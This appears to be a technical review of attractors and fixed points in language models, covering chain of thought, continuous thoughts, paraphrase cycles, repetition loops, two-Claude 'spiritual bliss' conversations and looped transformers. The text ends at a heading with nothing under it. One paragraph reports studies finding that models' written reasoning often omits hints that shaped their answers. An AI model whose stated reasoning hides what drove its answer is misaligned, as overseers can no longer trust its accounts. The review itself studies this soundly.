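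A problem's complexity class is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that reuse a block of layers. The models learned to combine the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. They failed to learn the same task with all 120 rearrangements (S₅), which is equally hard in theory, until the researchers first taught them to combine just two. The researchers attribute the failure to the size of the 120-by-120 table of combinations.

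### The repeated operation and its state

For attractor analysis, the repeated operation in chain of thought is the whole model together with the rule that picks a token. If x is the text so far, M the model and S the sampling rule, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = (xₜ, S(M(xₜ)))

The text grows with each token, so it has no fixed point, and neither does the key-value cache. The cache adds no information in principle, because the model can recompute it from the text. It holds intermediate results that the text leaves out, but only layers above the one that produced a result can use it. If layer 20 computes a result at one token, later tokens can use it from layer 21 upwards, but it can reach layer 1 only through the written token.

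Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each written token carries at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and less if some tokens are more likely than others. By comparison, the final-layer vector of the 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. One token is enough to record the order of five objects, which takes about seven bits, but a state that needs far more than 17 bits has to be spread over many tokens.

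Choosing a token also makes the Jacobian uninformative. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the derivative of its output with respect to the scores is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. For example, if the top two scores are 2.00 and 1.99, raising the second by 0.005 leaves the choice unchanged, but raising it by 0.02 changes the token and possibly everything after it. With random sampling, the same text can also have different successors, so the analyst has to fix the random numbers or study probabilities.

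One can still test whether written states converge by starting from different ones and seeing whether they merge. Suppose the state is the order of five objects, and each step applies the move 21345, which swaps the first two. Every order returns after two steps, and two different orders never become the same, so there is no attractor that draws in other orders. If a model makes one copying error but otherwise follows the rule, the error lasts to the end. If the rule were instead to sort the objects alphabetically, every order would become ABCDE in one step, and an earlier error in the order would disappear. In both cases the task's rule determines whether the states converge, so convergence is not by itself a finding about the network.

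### Continuous thoughts

Some models feed a vector back in place of a token. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the final-layer vector at the last position becomes the next input vector, called a continuous thought. If C is the cache, the step is

zₜ₊₁ = M(zₜ, Cₜ)

This map is differentiable, so training can adjust earlier thoughts according to their effect on the answer. With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut did better than written reasoning on a test of logical planning (97.0% versus 77.5%) but worse on school mathematics problems (34.1% versus 42.9%). *Soft Thinking* (2025) uses an intermediate approach, feeding back an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's probability for each token.

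A vector can carry more information than a written token, and this matters in theory as well. The proof that logarithmically many written tokens add little power depends on listing every possible chain, which isn't feasible for vectors of thousands of numbers because they have far too many possible values. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites related results for looped transformers, which can match any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations and are strictly more powerful when that number is logarithmic.

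Differentiability removes only one of the obstacles to fixed-point analysis. Each thought adds entries to the cache, so z is not a complete state and can change again after repeating once. Hao and colleagues also used only about six thoughts per problem, too few for the answer to depend much on long-run behaviour.

The fixed-point studies that Zhang and colleagues review concern looped transformers, where the state has a constant size, rather than continuous thoughts. One way to bring the method to Coconut would be to keep the cache of the question and discard those of all earlier thoughts:

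zₜ₊₁ = M(zₜ, C_question)

The question is then a constant input, and z is the whole state if its position label also stays the same, so an analyst can search for fixed points with ordinary methods. But this changes the model, so the analyst would have to check that it still answers correctly before using its fixed points to explain the original.

### Whether the text carries the computation

Calling chain of thought "externalised recurrence" suggests that the model stores its intermediate results in the text and continues from them. This is partly supported by theory: if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a fixed-depth model that tracks arbitrarily long shuffles must be sending information back through its tokens. But the tokens need not mean what a reader takes them to mean, and the model need not rely on them for questions it could answer in one pass.

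Tests with meaningless text help separate the two possibilities. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022) in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. Dots return no result to the first layer, so they add no depth, but they do add positions where the model can compute in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that transformers could learn to benefit from such tokens on two artificial tasks, although only with specially designed training.

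In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning itself, cutting chains short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. On some tasks the answer seldom changed, which suggests that the model had not relied on the text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hints that affected their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. This shows that the text can omit something that influenced the answer, though the steps it does contain may still affect it. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

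A shuffle allows a sharper test because the two explanations predict different answers. Suppose an experimenter changes the second written order in the earlier table from DBAEC to BDAEC and lets the model continue. If the model works from the written order, the remaining two moves will give DBAEC and then ABDEC. If it recomputes the order from the list of moves, which is still visible, it will end with the original answer, ADBEC. Repeating the test with shuffles of different lengths would show whether the model starts to depend on its written orders when the shuffle becomes too long to compute in a single pass.

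## Testing for attractors in generated text and conversations

Researchers can feed a language model's output back to it in units larger than a single token, for example by having it rewrite a paragraph many times or having two copies exchange replies. Such runs often end in repetition, which some researchers call an attractor. Whether the term fits depends on how they define the state and a single step.

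| Process | One step | Complete state | Can the state recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | One token | All the text so far, or the last K tokens if the model reads only those | Only with a limited window |
| Repeated rewriting | One rewrite | The latest version, if the model does not see earlier ones | Yes |
| Conversation between two models | One turn | The whole conversation | No, it grows |

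Rewriting is the simplest case, because a text can be identical to its own rewrite. A conversation, like any growing text, keeps getting longer, so only a summary of it can settle, such as its subject or the wording of the latest reply.

### Sampling makes the process a Markov chain

If the software picks tokens at random, the process is a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. Zekri and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Two concepts replace fixed points and attractors:

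- A **recurrent set** is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it has entered, and within which it can get from any state to any other.
- A **stationary distribution** π gives each state a probability that one more step leaves unchanged: π(y) = Σₓ π(x)P(x, y), where P(x, y) is the probability of going from x to y.

Suppose a model reads only the last K tokens and generates text indefinitely. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can get from any sequence of K tokens to any other in K steps. All these sequences therefore form a single recurrent set, and the model can escape any loop, though this can take a long time. For example, if "blah" follows "blah" with probability 0.999, the repetition lasts 1,000 tokens on average.

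Top-p sampling can change this, because it keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and the next "blah" has a probability of 0.95, the software discards every other token. The text can't leave the loop until that probability falls below 0.9.

Short runs can make a temporary state look permanent. Suppose a conversation is about either music or sport, and switches with probability 0.01 at each turn. In the long run it spends half its time on each, but a conversation about music has an 86% chance of staying on music for the next 15 turns. The matrix of transition probabilities has an eigenvalue of 0.98, so the effect of the starting subject decays with a time constant of about 50 turns. If the subject instead switches with probability 0.99, the eigenvalue is −0.98, and the conversation alternates between the two subjects in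 a noisy two-step cycle.

### A protocol for text

An experimenter who wants to show that generated text has an attractor should take these steps:

1. Specify the state, the step, the prompt and the sampling rule.
2. Choose a measure of distance and a threshold before looking at the results. Wording and meaning need separate measures, since a text can settle in one and not the other.
3. Start from different texts that could plausibly end in the same place, with several random seeds for each.
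4. Continue well past the point of apparent convergence.
5. Disturb the text once after it has converged, and compare it with an undisturbed run. If the text grows, repeat the test with the earlier text removed, because the model could otherwise return simply by copying it.
6. Change the temperature and the prompt.
7. Compare the results with a baseline, such as the distance between two independent rewrites of the same text.

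### Repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, gave eight models 1,000 English sentences to paraphrase, then had each model paraphrase its own output for 15 rounds. In each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. They measured differences in wording with an edit distance d, which runs from 0 for identical texts to 1. Their score compares each paraphrase Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier:

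τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

The scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. Wang and colleagues interpret them as evidence of a two-step cycle, but the score alone cannot distinguish a cycle from a fixed point or from slow drift. The matrix of distances between all pairs of rounds can, as these invented values show:

| Rounds apart | Fixed point | Two-step cycle | Slow drift |
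|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score τ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

In the actual matrices, small and large distances alternate, so paraphrases an even number of rounds apart are more alike than those an odd number apart. This supports only an approximate cycle. For Llama 3 70B, paraphrases two rounds apart still differed by an average distance of 0.40.

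Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to the task, because a text is always an acceptable paraphrase of its own paraphrase. When they also showed the model the version before the current one and required the new version to differ from both, a three-step cycle appeared. A simple rule reproduces both results. Suppose a phrase has three wordings, a, b and c, in order of probability, and the model always picks the most probable wording other than the current one. Starting from c, it writes a, b, a, b. If it must also avoid the wording before the current one, it writes a, b, c, a, b, c.

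The two-step pattern persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, alternated between four models, or raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5. A prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered one model's score from 0.80 to 0.67. These results suggest that the pattern does not depend on one model or one prompt wording. But the pattern weakened when the researchers chose among the candidates at random instead of taking the most probable one.

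Scores were high on other tasks too, including 0.87 for repeated translation between English and Chinese. The prompts in that task alternate between the two directions, so the period of two is built in. The distance between texts in different languages is also set to 1, which creates the alternating pattern whatever the model does. The result is better described as an approximate fixed point of the round trip.

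Wang and colleagues tested the effect of disturbances by editing 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words. Because they never stopped editing, the test could not show whether a text returns to its former cycle. A recovered score would not show this either. Under the simple rule above, a text with two phrases can alternate between (a, a) and (b, b), or between (a, b) and (b, a). Changing one phrase moves the text permanently from one cycle to the other, yet the score soon returns to 1.

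The 1,000 starting sentences also don't show how large any basin is, because they have different meanings, and runs that preserve meaning should not end in the same place. One could map a basin by starting from several people's paraphrases of one sentence and checking whether the runs merge.

Wang and colleagues compare the distance of 0.33 under the more demanding prompt with a baseline of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the cycle, because all versions after the first round are in a model's own style. Other measurements are better evidence of convergence. Over successive rounds, the ten candidates became more alike, and the model could predict the previous text from the next almost as well as the next from the previous.

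### Repetition loops

Models can also get stuck repeating a word or sentence within a single text. *Defying Transformers* (2025) recounts how Holtzman and colleagues (2019) revealed this problem and proposed top-p sampling to reduce it, but later models still have it.

If a model reads only the last K tokens and always picks the most probable next one, it must eventually loop. There are finitely many possible K-token windows, so one has to recur, and everything after it then repeats. This doesn't explain why loops appear so early, because the number of possible windows is enormous. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a window of 1,000 tokens, that number has more than 5,000 digits. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) gives an example, chosen because its loop starts early, in which a model was repeating one sentence about art within its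 first hundred tokens.

They argue that attractors are generally not well defined for high-dimensional random systems such as language models. Instead, they measure how much of the state space a run explores in a limited time. Their measure, the correlation dimension, is the number d in

share of pairs of states closer than ε ∝ εᵈ

The dimension d is 1 for points spread along a curve and 2 for points spread over a surface. The test uses the model's log-probabilities for the next token as the state. It counts a completion as collapsed if d falls to 8 or below, which can happen before the text repeats word for word.

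Most of the main results come from Qwen3-4B-Base continuing one passage about the philosopher Heidegger. At a temperature of 0.7, only 8% of 1,000-token completions avoided collapse. Collapse still occurred when the researchers adjusted the temperature to keep the entropy of the next token constant, so falling randomness cannot be the whole explanation. The length of the completion also matters. In the tests of text quality at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, 84% of 1,000-token completions avoided collapse, but at 1.0 only 6% of 4,000-token completions did.

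The strongest evidence about the cause of collapse comes from an intervention by Du and Tanaka-Ishii, who weakened the cache along the directions in which the cached values of successive tokens were most strongly correlated. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of completions without collapse from 8% to 56%. Weakening the same number of random directions helped less. These persistent directions therefore contribute to collapse, at least in the models they tested.

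This study covers temperature well, and its appendices add other prompts and larger models, but it does not test what happens when a loop is disturbed after it has formed. An experimenter could insert a new sentence and see whether the repeated sentence returns, then run the test again with all but one of the earlier repetitions deleted. If the repeated sentence returns only when the earlier repetitions are kept, the loop depends on copying from them.

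Looping matters for reasoning models because they write long chains of text before answering. Du and Tanaka-Ishii cite studies that found more looping at lower temperatures, including one of reasoning models by Pipis and colleagues (2025).

### Tokens that reproduce themselves

*Defying Transformers* describes an exact search for the simplest loops. The search gives a model each token in its vocabulary by itself and checks whether the most probable next token is the same one.

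| Model | Self-reproducing tokens, base version | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 95 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 802 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 217,240 | 118,373 |

The Gemma counts cover a large part of its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. This may be partly because the search omits the start marker that Gemma normally receives before any text.

In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, a token that reproduces itself once will do so forever under this rule. When all the tokens are identical, attention averages identical values, so the model makes the same prediction after 1,000 copies as after one, apart from rounding. Repetition therefore does not reinforce itself in this case, and any growth in the probability of a repeated word must involve other tokens in the text.

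Some of these tokens probably repeat because they do so in the training data. "Blah" is one such token in OLMo 2 13B, and that model's data contains ten repetitions of it in a row 66,000 times. But a self-reproducing token is not necessarily an attractor. For some tokens, repetition was the most likely continuation but still had a probability close to 0, so with ordinary sampling the model would almost always write something else. The search also does not test whether normal text ever leads to these loops.

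A second search allows mixtures of tokens. It starts from a random vector x, computes the model's probabilities for the next token, and averages the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, to get the next x. In most models, ten random starts led to one or two fixed points, usually within a few dozen steps. When the model generated a sequence of 100 such vectors, most of these points were stable. For one version of Qwen3 1.7B, however, an initial error of about 0.000002 grew to more than 1.

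The search's repeated updates can converge to a point that is unstable during generation because the two tests use different systems. The search gives the model a single vector each time and discards the previous one, while generation keeps all the earlier vectors in the cache.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4. Researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the models soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Most went on to profuse gratitude and, by 30 turns, to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Anthropic called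 this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

The pattern also appeared in automated safety evaluations that gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions reached the state within 50 turns. This is the more informative figure because the starting points were less similar to each other and to the final state. Conversations about other things can therefore end up in this state, although most of these did not.

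When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual phase, which therefore depends on a rule that makes the models continue.

By the protocol's criteria, the evidence shows a strong tendency under particular conditions. Anthropic ran many conversations and varied the setting, but reported word and emoji counts without a fixed criterion for entering the state. It also gave no baseline counts from other long conversations, which matters for common words on the list such as "every" and "always". The experiments did not test how conversations responded to a disturbance, and they stopped at 30 turns, so we don't know whether the conversations would have stayed in the state.

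In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander credits nostalgebraist with a good partial explanation and adds his own. He suggests that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious gave it a hippie-like character, with a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, and that this bias accumulates when the model builds on its own output with no user to bring it back to a task. He compares this to asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image repeatedly, where small changes add up to a grotesque caricature.

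A one-line model shows what this explanation requires. Let s be the amount of spiritual content in a turn, a the factor by which it carries over to the next turn, and b the bias that each turn adds:

sₜ₊₁ = a·sₜ + b

With b = 0.01 and s starting at 0, s levels off near 0.1 if a = 0.9. If a = 1, s grows without limit but reaches only 0.3 after 30 turns. If a = 1.1, each turn amplifies what came before, and s reaches about 1.6 in the same number of turns. A slight bias would therefore dominate within 30 turns only if the models amplified each other's spiritual content rather than just preserved it. The bias was also not slight here, since nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness early on. Alexander's explanation is more useful for the later change from philosophy to bliss. Scoring each turn for spiritual content would show whether that change was gradual, as he proposes.

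Later models' conversations ended differently. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, all starting from variations on an instruction to act freely.

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss, with celebratory emoji and affirmations in capitals | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
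| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular discussion of being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss state did not appear in the 4.5 generation or later ones. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Connecting two language models, or even two copies of Claude, therefore does not generally produce spiritual content. Repetition is more widespread. Anthropic observed that without an outside goal, the models either signalled an end to the conversation or drifted into repetitive loops. Some of these end states may simply result from requiring a model to keep replying when there is nothing left to discuss.

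To test for an attractor, an experimenter could wait until a conversation has reached one of these states, insert a request to plan a train journey at turn 25, and let the two copies continue for another 50 turns. In half of the trials, the experimenter would delete everything before the request. If the old pattern returned only when the earlier text was still there, the models would probably be picking it up from that text. If it also returned without the earlier text, the conversation would have reached it from an unrelated start, which is much better evidence of a large basin.

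## Finding fixed points in transformers that reuse their layers

In most looped transformers, a few ordinary layers first convert the prompt into vectors e, and a few more turn the final state into a prediction. Between them, the model applies the same block of layers several times:

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ, e)

where hᵣ is the residual stream at all token positions after r passes. This has the same form as a recurrent network's update with a constant input, so fixed-point analysis applies directly. Each pass computes its keys and values from the current stream, so h is the complete state.

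Feeding e in at every pass, which researchers call input injection, keeps the prompt constant. If the prompt entered only through the starting state, a loop that reached the same fixed point from every starting state would give the same answer to every prompt.

### Designs that loop

Dehghani and colleagues introduced layer reuse in transformers in 2018 with the Universal Transformer. In 2019, Bai and colleagues proposed deep equilibrium models, which define the output as the fixed point and use a numerical solver to find it. Looped language models with billions of parameters followed in 2025. Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters and typically makes 32 passes through its repeated layers. Ouro, by Zhu and colleagues, comes in versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and makes four passes. *Parcae* (2026) introduced a model that limits the size of the matrices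 that carry the state and prompt into each pass, to keep the residual stream from growing without limit.

Fixed-point analysis does not suit every model that reuses layers. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a model that applies each layer twice before moving on to the next. The repeated map is then a single layer, and two applications are too few for its long-run behaviour to matter.

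### Solving for the fixed point and training through it

The simplest way to find a fixed point is to keep running the block. Deep equilibrium models can instead solve F(h, e) − h = 0 with a root finder such as Anderson acceleration, which combines several earlier states to predict where the sequence is heading. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) points out that a root finder can also return unstable fixed points, which repeated passes would move away from.

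Training requires the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the weights θ. Differentiating both sides of h* = F(h*, e) gives

dh*/dθ = J dh*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ, so dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of one pass at h*. The formula uses only the fixed point, so the computer does not have to store the earlier passes. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse equals I + J + J² + …, and many models save time by keeping only the first term. For F = 0.9h + θ, the fixed point is 10θ and the true derivative is 10, but the first term gives 1. With 0.5 in place of 0.9, the derivative is 2 and the first term gives half of it. The shortcut therefore underestimates the slowest modes most.

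Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, use this approach in what they call Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, proposes an output vector y₀, and a smaller looped block solves

y* = T(y* + y₀)

In a test model with 60 million parameters, computing the full inverse improved perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and used 4.8 times as much memory. The shortcut is riskier in small puzzle-solving models. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite one whose accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 56.5% with a one-step gradient.

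They compare an Attractor Model with 770 million parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens. The Attractor Model is ahead on two of four measures and slightly behind on the other two, including validation perplexity (12.09 against 11.95), though they report that it outperforms the transformer. They also argue that training discourages unstable loops because (I − J)⁻¹ becomes very large when an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. But their language models use the shortcut, which leaves out this factor, so the argument does not explain why those models are stable.

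After training, the backbone's proposal was already close to the fixed point. The models performed best after one pass through the loop and nearly as well with none. The loop does have a fixed point, but the backbone's ordinary layers bring the state most of the way there, and the loop's Jacobian does not explain how.

### How to test a loop for convergence

The analyst runs the trained model far beyond its training depth and records each token's state after every pass. The absolute change between passes is ‖hᵣ − hᵣ₋₁‖, and the relative change is this distance divided by ‖hᵣ₋₁‖. Both measures are necessary because relative change can fall just because the state's norm grows. Cosine similarity can mislead for the same reason.

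Small steps do not prove that the state is near its destination. If each step is c times as long as the one before, the distance still to travel is at most

last step × c/(1 − c)

After a last step of 2%, the state can move at most another 2% if c = 0.5, but up to another 98% if c = 0.98. If the steps shrink even more slowly, the state may never settle. For example, if the rth step has length 1/r and all steps point in the same direction, the 128th step is shorter than 0.01, but the state moves another 0.69 over the next 128 passes.

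The next test is to restart the loop from other states while keeping the prompt the same. Anil and colleagues run the loop on two prompts, restart each prompt from the other's final state, and calculate the cosine similarity between its old and new results. A score of 1 means that both results point in the same direction. Measuring the distance between them as well would reveal differences in length. These starting states are more informative than small random disturbances because the model produces them, but for a different problem.

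At a suspected fixed point, the analyst computes the spectral radius of J. J is very large for a whole prompt, but because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, its eigenvalues are those of the blocks containing the derivatives of each token's next state with respect to its own current state. The analyst can therefore find the radius one token at a time. Even when the radius is below 1, a disturbance may grow at first as it spreads to later tokens.

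A state that does not settle may be on an orbit. Comparing hᵣ with hᵣ₋₂, hᵣ₋₃ and so on reveals short cycles, as it did for repeated paraphrases. Frequency analysis can find longer or less regular orbits.

### Convergence and drift in four language models

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 passes on 256 randomly chosen school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. One of the models was a Llama model that other researchers had converted to a looped design after its original training.

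| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Typical passes in training | Prompt fed in at every pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Converges |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Converges |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Converges |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

The main measure was the distance from each state to the state after pass 128. This distance is zero at pass 128 by definition, so the evidence for convergence is how early it becomes small. In the first three models, it became small within a few passes. Ouro's state kept moving, although the change per pass also became small. 128 passes is 32 times Ouro's training depth but only four times Huginn's, so the comparison is less favorable to Ouro. However, Parcae converged at 16 times its training depth.

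Even after the loop converges, the stream can change from layer to layer inside the block. Suppose one layer halves its input and the next adds 1. If the block starts at 2, the first layer produces 1 and the second returns to 2. The state after each layer is the same in every pass, but the two states differ. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole block has a fixed point, the state at every layer boundary is a fixed point of the same loop started from that boundary. At the fixed point, the model therefore repeats the same cycle of states in every pass, which they call a cyclic fixed point. Starting the loop at a different boundary does not change the nonzero eigenvalues of its Jacobian, but it can change how much a disturbance grows at first.

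Attention patterns also converge, since they depend on the residual stream. In retrofitted Llama, each pass through the loop repeated much the same sequence of broad and narrow attention as the layers of an ordinary Llama model, with an average correlation of 0.89. For Huginn the correlation was −0.24, so a loop can converge without imitating an ordinary stack of layers.

### Why input injection matters

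Ouro differs from the other three models in several ways. To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with different forms of normalisation, with and without injection. Every version without injection was unstable. Most versions with injection had stable fixed points, but the one with Ouro's normalisation did not. In further tests with 16 layers, some models with injection oscillated instead of settling to a fixed point.

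Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found a similar effect in trained models. Only 12.4% of tokens converged within the step limit when the backbone's proposal entered just as the starting state, compared with 99.7% when the loop added the proposal at every pass.

To explain the effect, Blayney and colleagues adopt a description of the loop from Parcae:

x′ = Ax + Be + R

Here x is the current state and x′ is the next. A determines how much of the current state carries over directly, B adds the prompt, and R contains all the nonlinear parts, including attention and the MLPs. Without R, the state converges for every prompt only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. A loop without injection carries the state over unchanged, so A is the identity and its spectral radius is 1. With injection, a learned matrix combines the state and the prompt, and standard initialization of that matrix gives A a spectral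 radius below 1 in large models.

The trained values were 0.48 for retrofitted Llama, 0.45 for retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 for retrofitted OLMo-2. Blayney and colleagues also report 0.24 for Huginn, but they warn that the equation does not hold for Huginn or Ouro because both normalise the residual stream. The Huginn figure is therefore not evidence of stability.

Even where the equation holds, the radius of A is not the radius of the loop's Jacobian, which also includes the derivative of R. The map

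x′ = 0.5x + tanh(x)

shows the difference. Its linear part has a radius of 0.5, but the slope at 0 is 1.5, so 0 is unstable. The map also has two stable fixed points, at about ±1.915, and the starting value determines which one it reaches. A value of A below 1 therefore establishes neither that a given fixed point is stable nor that there is only one.

The strongest evidence that A matters comes from an experiment that changed little else. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models (140 million parameters) with a single number ρ in place of A, using at most 16 passes in training. Beyond 16 passes, the length of the stream and the model's perplexity stayed steady when ρ was 0.25, but when ρ was 1 the stream kept growing and perplexity rose.

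The training method also matters. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained Huginn-style models at a constant depth of five passes. Running 64 passes at test time raised perplexity by more than 25% when they had sent gradients back through all five passes in training, but by at most 2% when they had sent them through only the last two. Ouro's drift may therefore come partly from training at a small, constant number of passes, not only from the lack of injection.

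### Orbits and tokens that settle at different times

Geiping and colleagues (2025) had already seen states in Huginn that did not settle but followed orbits or kept drifting. They called the drifting ones sliders. To find out how common these states were, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, 0.14% of tokens failed to do so, and 2.81% of problems contained at least one such token. Replacing that prompt with padding of the same length lowered the share of tokens to 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase.

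These percentages depend on a generous definition of a fixed point. A token counted as fixed if its cosine similarity with its final state was at least 0.95 in 90% of the passes analysed, so a small orbit that stayed within about 18 degrees of the final state would also count. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures vary considerably with them, although orbits remained rare under every setting they tried.

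Tokens that do settle take different numbers of passes. Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as converged once its relative change fell below 2% and stayed there. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and the number of passes it needed was only 0.14. Although later tokens attend to earlier ones, a token can settle approximately while tokens it hardly uses are still changing. An average over the prompt can hide the few tokens that are still changing, including the last one, which the model uses to make its prediction.

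Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so adding a token does not change their fixed points. One way to test whether the earlier tokens have reached their fixed points is to store only the keys and values from each one's last pass and let the new token use them at every pass. If they have, this should make little difference. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which it barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but caused Ouro's to collapse. In their own 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with full gradients at a constant depth, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 21.2%.

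### Path independence and harder problems

Anil and colleagues call a computation path independent if it ends in the same behaviour from every starting state. Repeatedly applying the map x′ = (x + 1)/2 is path independent because x approaches 1 from any starting value, while repeatedly applying x′ = x + 1 is not, because the result depends on the starting value and the number of steps. The definition also allows the computation to end in a cycle, as long as every starting state leads to the same one.

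A path-independent loop should be able to use extra passes on harder problems, since more passes bring it closer to a result that does not depend on the starting point. Anil and colleagues tested this by training models on small problems, such as 9 × 9 mazes and 32-bit strings, then testing them on larger ones. Models with higher restart scores made better use of extra passes. In the bit-string task, the model had to say after each bit whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Starting from random states during training improved results on harder cases of this task, while penalizing path independence made them worse. These interventions are better evidence than the correlation that path independence helps, although each may have affected training in other ways.

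Zhang and colleagues found that restart scores did not predict which of 16 training runs would work on longer inputs. The two results are compatible, because path independence may distinguish good designs from bad ones without distinguishing between runs of the same design.

A fixed point shows little about the computation that led to it, because once the state has settled, skipping a pass changes nothing and every later pass has the same Jacobian. In 50 models whose performance on longer inputs varied widely, skipping one pass preserved every correct answer. The analyst therefore has to look at the passes before convergence.

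Zhang and colleagues record the pass after which the answer at each position stops changing. If a shortcut solves all positions at once, this pass number stays about the same for longer inputs. It grows with the logarithm of the input length if the model combines moves in pairs, and in proportion to the length if it works through them in order. Standard transformers had learned to combine moves on such tasks, but the looped models worked in order, solving a roughly constant number of positions per pass, close to the minimum that training required. For example, a model that had to process n moves in n/2 passes solved about two positions per pass.

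More passes did not always improve accuracy. On shuffles of four objects with 32 moves, the average accuracy of one group of models rose from 38% after four passes to 97% after 16, then fell to 78% after 48. Some of the correct answers were therefore not at stable fixed points, even though they had appeared at the right time for the training task.

### Stored evidence and finished results

The fixed points of a sentiment network and those of a looped transformer satisfy the same equation but do different jobs.

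| | Sentiment network | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One word | One pass through the block |
| Constant input | Usually zero, chosen by the analyst | The prompt |
| Fixed points for that input | Many, along a line | One, if the loop is path independent |
| What decides the final state | The words read so far | The prompt |
| Effect of an eigenvalue near 1 | Long memory | Slow convergence |

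The sentiment network stores a running total as its position along the line, so removing the effect of the starting state would erase that total. In a path-independent loop, that effect has to disappear, because the result should depend only on the prompt.

The linear analysis changes accordingly. A word enters the sentiment network once and its effect then decays, whereas the prompt enters a loop at every pass. If a small change u in e moves the state by Bu per pass, the effects add up, and the fixed point moves by approximately

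(I − J)⁻¹Bu

In a mode with eigenvalue λ, the total effect is the effect of one pass multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). This multiplier is 2 when λ = 0.5 and 10 when λ = 0.9. An analyst can use the formula to predict which changes to a prompt will alter the final result, then check the prediction by making those changes and running the loop again.

### Whether convergence means that the answer is correct

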